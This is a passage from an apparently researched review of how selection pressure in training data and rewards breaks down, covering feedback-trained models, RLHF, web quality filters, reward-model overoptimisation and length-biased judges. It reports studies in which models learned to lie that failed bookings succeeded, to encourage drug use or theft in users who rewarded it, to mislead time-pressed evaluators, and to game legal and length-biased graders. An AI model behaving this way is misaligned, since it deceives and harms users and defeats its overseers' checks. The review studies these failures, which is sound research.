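In the experiments so far, the audience had no particular taste for deception. In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave simulated users such tastes to find out how readily a model would exploit them. They trained Llama 3 8B on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the model talked to users, and the researchers trained it to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. In preliminary experiments, a form of filtered imitation gave similar results.

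The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, since users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted encouragement. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, though the original model rarely showed them.

In a more realistic version of the therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The harmful responses would barely change an average over all users, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no increase after training. A side trait can therefore be rare in the selected data overall but appear in nearly all responses to the users who reward it.

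Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best on every task. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour.

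Another approach is to include the side trait in the score. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how far a listener's beliefs were from the truth after each message, for example whether a buyer wrongly believed that a house was large. Models deceived in about 26% of turns without being told to. Training with a penalty for deception reduced it by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. Both the penalty and the evaluation relied on language-model judges, so some of the improvement may come from learning what those judges overlook.

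### What a simulated audience can show

A simulated audience lets researchers give a model thousands of ratings under controlled conditions, without exposing anyone to dangerous advice. It can show what a model learns from an audience with certain tastes, how quickly it learns, and whether a filter stops it. The simulation study by Williams and colleagues is strong evidence that if even a small group of users rewards harmful answers and the model can identify them, training on their ratings can produce harmful behaviour aimed at those users.

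Experiments with simulated audiences cannot show how common a taste for misleading messages is among real people, or how often a deployed model would exploit it. The simulated customers in *Moloch's Bargain* saw only the two pitches, so they had no way to punish a false claim about the product. Real customers can look up a product, return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that people's outside knowledge might reduce the harm. They also note that a simulated audience may prefer messages in its own style. If it does, part of a higher win rate comes from imitating that style.

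El and Zou point out that software agents may increasingly do people's shopping. The simulated audience would then be much like the real one, and its blind spots would directly affect real purchases.

### Human evaluators with little time

Experiments with real people have given less consistent results. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a reward model based on human judgments. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, it wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to check them. During training, the researchers scored programs more simply, by whether they passed the two easiest tests.

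Training made evaluators approve the story answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and the programs 14 points more often, while correctness barely improved. With a general reward model, the share of wrong story answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators reported that the model had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that were harder to read.

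In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious flaws in the story experiment. The program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, and the reward model never saw the story. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by arguing more convincingly. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

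Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result.

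In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitated people who lack the time to read it. This design is a reasonable way to study weak supervision, but it doesn't support the original claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because their paper did not disclose these limits and a developer would normally try to avoid them.

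Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger remaining evidence that a model can learn to get incorrect work past human reviewers. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems after training on user feedback, as in the GPT-4o episode described later.

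### Persuading people about politics

The largest experiment with real people compared training a model to imitate successful conversations with using a reward model to select its replies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults changed after they discussed political issues with language models. A search-enabled model rated the accuracy of the models' claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

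Fine-tuning two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage had no significant effect on persuasion (a gain of 0.26 percentage points), but the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points. Separately, using a reward model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

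The first result differs from the pattern in *Moloch's Bargain*, since imitating winners increased neither persuasion nor deception. This may partly be luck, because how far someone's opinion moves depends on the person and the issue as well as on the model's arguments, and the 9,000 conversations probably included many people who were easy to persuade. The earlier stage also used GPT-4o, and the Llama models may have become more accurate by copying it. The reward model compared replies at the same point in the same conversation, which removes the differences between people and issues. The experiment didn't use it to choose training data, but a developer could.

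Hackenburg and colleagues then examined whether false claims had caused the gain in persuasion. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the reward model's choices added about one claim per conversation. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones helped. When they told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness didn't increase.

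This suggests that the reward model selected for the number of claims, and that accuracy fell because models that make more claims get more of them wrong. If so, a developer could remove false claims from the selected replies without losing much persuasiveness. However, the test with made-up information changed accuracy by only 2.5 points, which doesn't rule out that a much larger share of false claims would persuade people.

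## Experiments that filter web text by a quality score

Web pages don't come with an outcome like the winner of a game or an audience's reaction to an advertisement, so developers who train language models on web text often use a classifier to select which pages to keep. The pages usually come from Common Crawl, a public web archive.

### How a classifier becomes a filter

The developer starts with a small collection of trusted text, such as encyclopedia articles or good answers to questions. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The developer takes equal numbers of documents from the trusted collection and the raw web, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its content, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier gives each new page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how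 likely the page is to belong to the trusted collection. The developer then keeps the top-scoring fraction of the web.

The score measures a particular kind of resemblance to the trusted text. For a perfect classifier, it equals

T / (T + W),

where T is how common such a page is in the trusted collection and W is how common it is on the raw web. Suppose news reports make up 4% of both, while worked exercises make up 1% of the trusted collection and 0.1% of the web. News reports score 0.50 and worked exercises score 0.91. A strict filter keeps the exercises and drops the news, although the trusted collection contains four times as much news.

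Two classifiers recur in the experiments below. The trusted text for the DCLM classifier consists of chatbot-style answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. The FineWeb-Edu classifier is a small model trained to imitate a large language model's ratings of the educational value of web pages.

Quality filters vary widely in how much text they keep. The developers of GPT-3 kept about 1.3% of their web data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open model, describes using the DCLM classifier with a cut-off that kept about 65.6% of the web text for a late stage of training.

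### Accuracy that rises and then falls

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) is an early test of how strictly to filter web text. Gao trained a classifier to distinguish raw Common Crawl from OpenWebText2, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to. Following GPT-3's method, Gao drew a random threshold for each page, which let some low-scoring pages through. Gao tested six levels of strictness, which discarded 41%, 64%, 76%, 83%, 88% and 93% of the pages.

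At each setting, Gao filtered raw pages until 40 GB had passed. The strictest filter needed roughly nine times as many raw pages as the loosest, but all six training sets were the same size, so the shortage of data that complicated the StarCraft results cannot explain any differences between these results. Gao then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested them on 13 tasks, including common-sense questions, science questions and predicting the last word of a passage from a novel.

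Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter tightened. Some tasks showed no clear trend because the models scored near chance or the results were too noisy. On most of the others, accuracy also rose and then fell, with a turning point that varied by task. On almost every task, the strictest filter did not produce the best model. The error bars account for the limited number of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

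### Noise or lost variety

Gao attributes the fall to regressional failure, in which the top-scoring pages owe part of their score to error. But ordinary random error only slows the improvement from stricter selection without reversing it, as in the normal model. Gao's fuller explanation is that strict filtering favours pages that superficially resemble the trusted text, which sounds more like extremal failure.

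Lost variety is another possible cause, and it can happen even when the scores are accurate. The calculations earlier in the report treat the value of a selected set as the average value of its items. But a page's value also depends on the rest of the training set, so the thousandth clear explanation of fractions teaches a model less than the first page about kidney disease. A filter can therefore select better pages and still produce a worse training set.

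Gao tested for this by applying a second classifier, which distinguished books from OpenWebText, to each training set. The share of book-like text stayed nearly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. Accuracy on the novel passages also fell, but only after the filter had discarded roughly another 20% of the pages. Gao suggests that this lag arises because the test passages differ from the book collection. The share of text resembling medical abstracts followed a similar pattern to that of book-like text but began to drop earlier, and accuracy on medical questions fell suddenly.

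The second classifier was trained only on books and OpenWebText, so its scores mean little for text that resembles neither, such as spam or menus. This weakens the test, because some of the drop could come from discarding junk that the classifier happened to score as book-like.

Later work gives stronger evidence that removing text on a subject weakens a model's ability in it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) deliberately removed medical text from the training data. In their largest model (1.8 billion parameters), removing whole documents raised the prediction error on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing individual medical words and phrases instead raised it to that of an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth. Abilities in other subjects hardly changed. A quality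 filter that accidentally discards most medical pages should have a similar but milder effect.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on equal-sized selections. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which kept about the top 15% of the text, raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.2%. But it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 57.5% to 56.0%, and on PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, from 71.3% to 69.9%.

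Wettig and colleagues then fixed the proportions of topics and formats and used the filter only to choose pages within each category. The average rose to 56.2%, HellaSwag to 62.5% and PIQA to 73.3%. They had tuned the proportions partly for HellaSwag, so the recovery on PIQA is better evidence that the filter had removed useful kinds of pages.

The change in variety also produced most of the filter's benefit. Copying FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats, without using its scores to choose individual pages, kept up to 84% of the gain. The filter apparently helped mainly by selecting more science and academic writing, and hurt by selecting less of everything else. Copying only the DCLM filter's mix worked much less well, so that classifier also seems to find better pages within each category.

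*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the DCLM filter with a method that ignores quality and repeatedly adds the pages least like those already selected. Each model had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows accuracy on seven language tasks and the error in predicting computer code, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. In the last two columns, code from a separate source made up 30% of the training data.

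| Web pages | Accuracy | Code error | Accuracy, code added | Code error, code added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 47.7% | 2.73 | 49.3% | 0.645 |
| Top 40% by quality score | 50.2% | 2.67 | 51.5% | 0.637 |
| 40% chosen for variety | 48.9% | 2.56 | 49.9% | 0.625 |

The quality filter gave the best results on language, and selecting for variety gave the best results on code, even with code added separately. Ma and colleagues describe the filter's effect as a collapse in diversity, but discarding 60% of the pages still improved results on code over random selection, though by less than selecting for variety did.

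Lost variety explains Gao's results better than random error does. It predicts that accuracy will fall, that accuracy on different tasks will peak at different filtering strengths, and that the abilities that depend most on the missing text will suffer. Repeating Gao's experiment with the same mix of topics at every filtering strength would test this explanation directly.

### Higher benchmark scores, worse prediction of trusted text

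Nait Saada and colleagues checked whether filtering brings a model closer to the trusted text. They trained 350-million-parameter models on progressively smaller fractions of the web, using several trusted collections and never repeating a page. They measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and *loss* (average error in predicting a text) on the trusted collection.

Accuracy generally rose as the filter tightened, although it dipped at the strictest settings when the trusted collection was mathematical web text. Loss on the trusted collection usually fell and then rose again. The exception was when ARC-Easy itself was the trusted collection, and both accuracy and loss kept improving. With two of the collections, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

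The formula T / (T + W) explains this. A strict filter selects pages that resemble the least web-like part of the trusted collection, like the worked exercises in the earlier example. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided one collection into tenths by score, tightening the filter steadily lowered loss on the top tenth but sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also the most similar to the benchmark questions.

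A developer who judged the filter by ARC-Easy would therefore tighten it, while one who used the trusted text would loosen it. Both measures are proxies. Nait Saada and colleagues think the discarded part of the trusted text is probably lower in quality, but their evidence is mostly that training on it improves benchmark scores less.

Two of their other results suggest that the score is a poor measure of quality at the top of its range. They trained each model on web pages from a separate range of scores. Models trained on pages with average scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than a model trained on that top 5%, possibly because the average pages were more varied. They also found that one classifier favoured short pages because its trusted collection contained shorter documents than the web. Changing the trusted documents did not remove this preference, which disappeared only when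 they trained the classifier against shorter web pages.

### Exam questions among the top-scoring pages

Benchmark scores may also rise because the filter selects pages that look like benchmarks. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) mixed 35 benchmark questions and their answers into 99,965 ordinary web pages and ranked everything with four classifiers. The questions came from MMLU (a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (math problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

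The DCLM classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. If such questions have leaked onto the web, keeping only the top 5% of pages by this classifier's score makes them about 20 times as common in the training data. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked the benchmark questions high. Both classifiers were trained on text that explains or teaches something, so they give high scores to questions with worked answers. The researchers' own classifier, trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not noticeably favour the questions.

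Godey and colleagues also searched the training data of two generations of the open model OLMo. They found 1% of MMLU questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second's, which included web text selected by the DCLM classifier. Other differences between the datasets may have contributed to the increase. The search also produced some false matches, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear in unrelated text.

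It is unclear how much of the gain from filtering comes from leaked test questions. OLMo 2 did 6.2 percentage points better on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the rest. But EuroLLM, which was trained on different data, had a gap of 6.4 points between the same two sets of questions, so the questions found in OLMo 2's data may be easier, or both models may have seen them. When Godey and colleagues deliberately added test questions to the late training of their own model, the questions had to make up about 16% of the data before the model matched a strong competitor. Accidental leaks are far rarer, so they probably explain only a small part of the gain. Pages that merely resemble exam questions could matter more, since they are much more common.

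A language-model judge rated the writing of models trained with the Gaperon filter above that of comparable models, but the Gaperon models scored lower on benchmarks. The filter may not be the cause, because the models differed in many other ways. In a small trial that changed only the web data, training on the top 10% of pages by Gaperon score gave about the same benchmark results as training on FineWeb-Edu.

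### When the unfiltered web wins

The experiments so far assume that there is more web text than the developer can use, but a strict filter can leave too little. The full DCLM filter leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens of a 240-trillion-token archive, less than the standard guideline recommends for a model with a trillion parameters. A developer with enough computing power to train on more must repeat the filtered pages or loosen the filter.

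In a small-scale experiment in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to a random pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share left | Tokens left (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 |
| Repetition | Pages without too much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 |
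| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three and similar filters | 13% | 87 |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages after removal of duplicates and selection by quality score | 2.1% | 14 |

They trained models of several sizes on each dataset and on the whole pool, with training that ranged from a short run to many passes over the same pages. Across all their experiments, the models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. They measured loss on three collections of English text: cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic texts. All three are much cleaner than the pool, which should, if anything, favour the filters.

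The smallest model never did as well when trained on the pool as when trained on the four looser filtered datasets, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the pool. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the pool than with any of the filtered datasets, and larger models reached that point earlier. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the pool, although most of the pool had failed the English filter and the tests were in English. As total training compute increased, the pool went from the worst dataset to the best.

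Repetition helps explain the result. Training for 11 billion tokens takes about 16 passes through the pool, but nearly 800 through DCLM-Baseline. To check whether DCLM-Baseline did worse only because it was tiny, Mohri and colleagues enlarged it to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb dataset contained. Large enough models, trained for long enough, still did better on the pool and the looser datasets.

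This doesn't contradict Gao, who compared training sets that were the same size after filtering, a fair test for a developer with web text to spare. Mohri and colleagues instead started every filter from the same pool, which fits a developer who has no more text to add. Their experiment is also weaker evidence about quality scores than its title suggests, because only DCLM-Baseline used one, at a single very strict setting. The results therefore don't show whether keeping the top half by quality score would have beaten using the whole pool.

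### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues next added two kinds of junk to the pool to see how much a model could tolerate. One was random strings of letters, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 invented words. The other was new web pages with their words shuffled. They added up to eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

Both kinds of junk harmed the smallest model, and the harm shrank as models grew. By about 11 billion tokens of training, most of the 330-million-parameter models trained with added shuffled pages had overtaken the one trained on the pool alone. The exception was the model with eight times as much shuffled text, which was still improving when training stopped. Shuffled pages still carry information, since words like "France" and "Paris" still appear together. Random strings, which carry no information, mostly left large models slightly worse off.

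A larger model can probably learn to treat junk as a separate kind of text. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model, in which mixing in unrelated tasks does no harm once the model has enough capacity to represent them all. The separation fails where the preceding text doesn't show which kind of text comes next. Models trained with shuffled pages lost their advantage in predicting the first word of a document, because nothing before that word shows whether the page is shuffled.

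Well-written falsehoods are harder to separate from good text, and Mohri and colleagues expect them to do harm. A filter's effect on them follows the same formula as for filtered imitation. Filtering helps only if it removes falsehoods at a higher rate than truths, which a filter for style may not do. Suppose 95% of the training text relevant to a question supports the right answer. If the filter keeps 10% of the correct text and 5% of the incorrect text, the share of correct text rises to 97%. If it keeps 1% of the correct text and 2% of the incorrect, the share falls to 90%.

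Mohri and colleagues also had a language model check web pages related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. The researchers chose subjects with rare, easily searched keywords, so the ratio may be much lower for topics that attract misinformation.

### Extrapolating to the whole archive

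The pool in the main experiment was more than 300,000 times smaller than the archive, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between RefinedWeb and no filter with pools of up to 10 billion tokens. With larger pools, models needed more passes over the data before training without a filter gave better results than RefinedWeb. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the smallest pool, three over a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten over the largest. For a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered data overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but showed no sign of doing so on the largest.

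From these crossing points, they estimated how much training compute the whole 240-trillion-token archive would need to beat RefinedWeb. One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assumed four passes over the data, and both gave about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less, and cited a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

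The two estimates agree closely but require very different models. At 10³⁰ operations, assuming 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and roughly 42 passes over the archive, while assuming four passes implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Both estimates also extend the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any the researchers tested. The full archive contains far more duplicate pages than a small random sample, and newer web pages contain more text written by AI. The evidence supports the direction of the trend much better than the figure of 10³⁰.

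### Matching the filter to the budget

By this estimate, filtering is still the right choice for a general English model trained on the whole archive. A developer with limited computing power can use only a small part of the web, so it is better to use a good part. Mohri and colleagues also found that filtered datasets gave better results when computing power was low, and they expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the bottleneck.

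Developers may reach the crossing point much sooner in languages with less web text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that keeping 10% to 20% of the pages consistently gave worse results than keeping 56%, whichever classifier selected them. One classifier helped in Spanish and slightly in French, but did worse than no filter in Arabic.

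Nait Saada and colleagues varied both model size and length of training and saw no clear trend in the best fraction of data to keep, whereas some other experiments found that the best filter depends on computing power. However, they never repeated data, and having to repeat data is what made a strict filter lose in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues.

Developers can also use a quality score without discarding everything below a cut-off. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes ranking pages within each of 24 topics and dividing each topic into 20 quality tiers, so that developers can set how much text to take from each of the 480 groups. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system that repeats pages from the better tiers more often. Ranking within topics preserves variety, and repeating good pages gives them more weight without necessarily removing the rest. Mohri and colleagues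 did not test this kind of weighting, so their evidence against discarding pages at large scale is not evidence against scoring them.

Developers often compare filters on small models because large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, a test on a model with 15 million parameters would have led a developer to reject the unfiltered pool, even though it was the best dataset for a well-trained model with 330 million.

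## Experiments that keep the answers a judge or checker approves

A developer can have a model write many answers to each prompt and keep only those that a reward model, a judge or an automatic checker approves. To find out when this stops improving the answers, researchers need to know how good the selected answers really are, but having people rate many thousands of answers is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by treating one reward model's scores as the true quality of the answers.

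### One reward model as the truth

Their gold measure was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as correct by definition. They used it to label pairs of answers to the same prompt, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used each small model to pick the best of n answers and scored its picks with the gold model. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell while the small model's own score kept rising, a pattern they call *overoptimisation*.

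They measured selection pressure by how far best-of-n selection moves the answers from the model's ordinary output. Suppose the small model scores an answer above a fraction u of all the answers the language model might write. Keeping the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and it works out as

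ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This distance is 0 when n is 1, and for large n it grows by about 2.3 with every tenfold increase. If d is its square root, the average gold score of the selected answers follows the curve

gold score = d(a − bd),

where the score is in standard deviations above the average unselected answer, and a and b depend on the small reward model and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted well.

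As an example, let a be 1 and b be 0.25.

| Answers per prompt (n) | Distance | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve peaks at d = a/2b, which is 2 here, or about 147 answers per prompt. A developer who generates 10 answers per prompt gets 83% of the highest possible gain. One who generates 60,000, about 400 times as many as at the peak, gets about two-thirds of it. The developer would put the selected answers in a training set, so a model that imitated them perfectly would have the same average gold score.

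Gao and colleagues attribute the two parts of the formula to different mechanisms. The small model's own score rises roughly in a straight line with d. They interpret the gap between that line's slope and the coefficient a as regressional failure, since selecting on the score partly selects for random error. They attribute most of the b term to extremal failure, in which selection reaches answers unlike those the small model learned from, because independent normal errors alone would never make the gold score fall. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but using four times as many different comparisons did.

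With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a slightly different curve, d(a − b ln d). Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n selection did for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

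Later experiments with the same design varied the amount of training data and the noise in its labels. Aouad and colleagues prove that if gold scores are normally distributed, no selection method can gain more than √2 × d standard deviations, however good the scorer. They recommend letting the distance grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their results held up fairly well when they added random noise that reversed about a third of the gold model's preferences. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that true reward fell more when labels were noisy or there was less training data, and that in some cases it fell as soon as selection began.

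### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues list the answers that a small reward model chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it chose a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000 it chose a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer, the sponge.

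The design therefore captures errors in learning from the gold model but misses any difference between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation. Human raters may prefer an answer that only appears to do what they asked, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn the same mistake. The design also misses flaws that the gold and small models share. The researchers also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

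### A score for sounding like a lawyer

The gap between score and quality is easier to see when questions have a definite right answer. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, but not for answering correctly.

The true reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Over the second half of training, it averaged 0.03, while the proxy reward averaged 1.02. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%.

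The model may have run out of room to answer. It was instructed to put its answer last, and the software cut every response off at 256 tokens. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to 250 over the second half, so many responses probably ended before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this from a learned tendency not to answer, and that a test with a higher limit would distinguish the two. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but this is based on only about 35 answers.

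The contrast between 1.02 and 0.03 exaggerates the harm because the two rewards have different scales, and the original model was so close to guessing that its true reward on the test questions was only about 0.10 (50% right minus 40% wrong). The loss of usable answers is better evidence of harm. The experiment also used a single training run and a deliberately crude proxy, although real judges have some of the same biases, especially toward longer answers.

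### How much judges like length

AlpacaEval asks GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model could gain just by writing more. They tested each model with ordinary prompts, with prompts to be as concise as possible, and with prompts to answer in as much detail as possible. The opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo with ordinary prompts. The table gives each model's win rate, with its length-controlled win rate in brackets.

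| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 22.9% (41.9%) | 9.4% (21.6%) | 9.2% (18.2%) |
| Ordinary | 50.0% (50.0%) | 15.8% (30.2%) | 15.7% (25.3%) |
| Detailed | 64.3% (51.6%) | 23.2% (33.8%) | 24.4% (30.3%) |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from half to nearly two-thirds. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 were level when both had ordinary prompts, but when only Claude 2.1 was asked for detail, its win rate was 24.4% and the older GPT-4's was 15.8%.

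The figures in brackets come from a statistical correction. Dubois and colleagues fitted the judge's choices with the formula

probability of a win = logistic(model + length + instruction),

where the logistic function converts any number into a probability. The model term represents how good the model is overall. The length term depends on how much longer its answer is than the opponent's, with diminishing effect for large differences. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the opponent than others. Setting the length term to zero then gives an estimate of the win rate the model would have if both answers were equally long.

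Correcting the ranking of models raised its correlation with user votes on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The models that dropped furthest were open models trained on preference data. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, but a ranking alone cannot show how they came to write them.

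Length-controlled win rates can also be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a model whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length specified in its instructions. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. That is an adversarial failure, since such replies hardly ever occur in an ordinary pool of answers, but if someone planted one, a filter based on a similar judge could keep it.

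Correcting for length is harder in training than in a benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 still rose and then fell as training moved the model further from its starting point. The formula from Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments fitted these win rates well. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

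A side trait can also grow without making answers longer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learned to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. One automatic checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, which is trivial to pass by citing extra features. The model began to do this, in one case citing eight features where three would have been enough. The explanations were of ordinary length, so a length correction would not have caught the padding.

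### The case for win rate

Despite these problems, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) make a serious argument that win rate is the right thing to measure. They prove in *Preference learning made easy* that it is the only kind of evaluation that respects both the preferences and the prevalences in preference data.

To respect preferences, an evaluation must give a higher score to an answer that the judge is more likely to prefer, given the same prompt and opposing answer. To respect prevalences, it must weight each case by how often it occurs. If a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, its score must be 0.7 times A's score plus 0.3 times B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and opposing answers.

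The proof is short in outline. Respecting prevalences means that any evaluation is an average over single cases, each with one prompt, one answer and one opposing answer. Respecting preferences means that the score in each case must be an increasing function of the judge's probability of preferring the model's answer. The evaluation is therefore

average of h(probability that the judge prefers the model's answer),

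where h can be any increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

The theorem rules out some popular alternatives, such as checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer in each pair of a fixed dataset. A model can do this perfectly and still almost never write either answer, so the check doesn't measure what the model produces.

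However, two choices of h that both satisfy the theorem can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose model X has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, while model Y has a 95% chance on half the prompts and a 20% chance on the rest. X has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% against 57.5%. If h is instead the logarithm of the odds, Y scores higher, 0.78 against 0.41. The theorem also leaves the choice of opponent to the developer.

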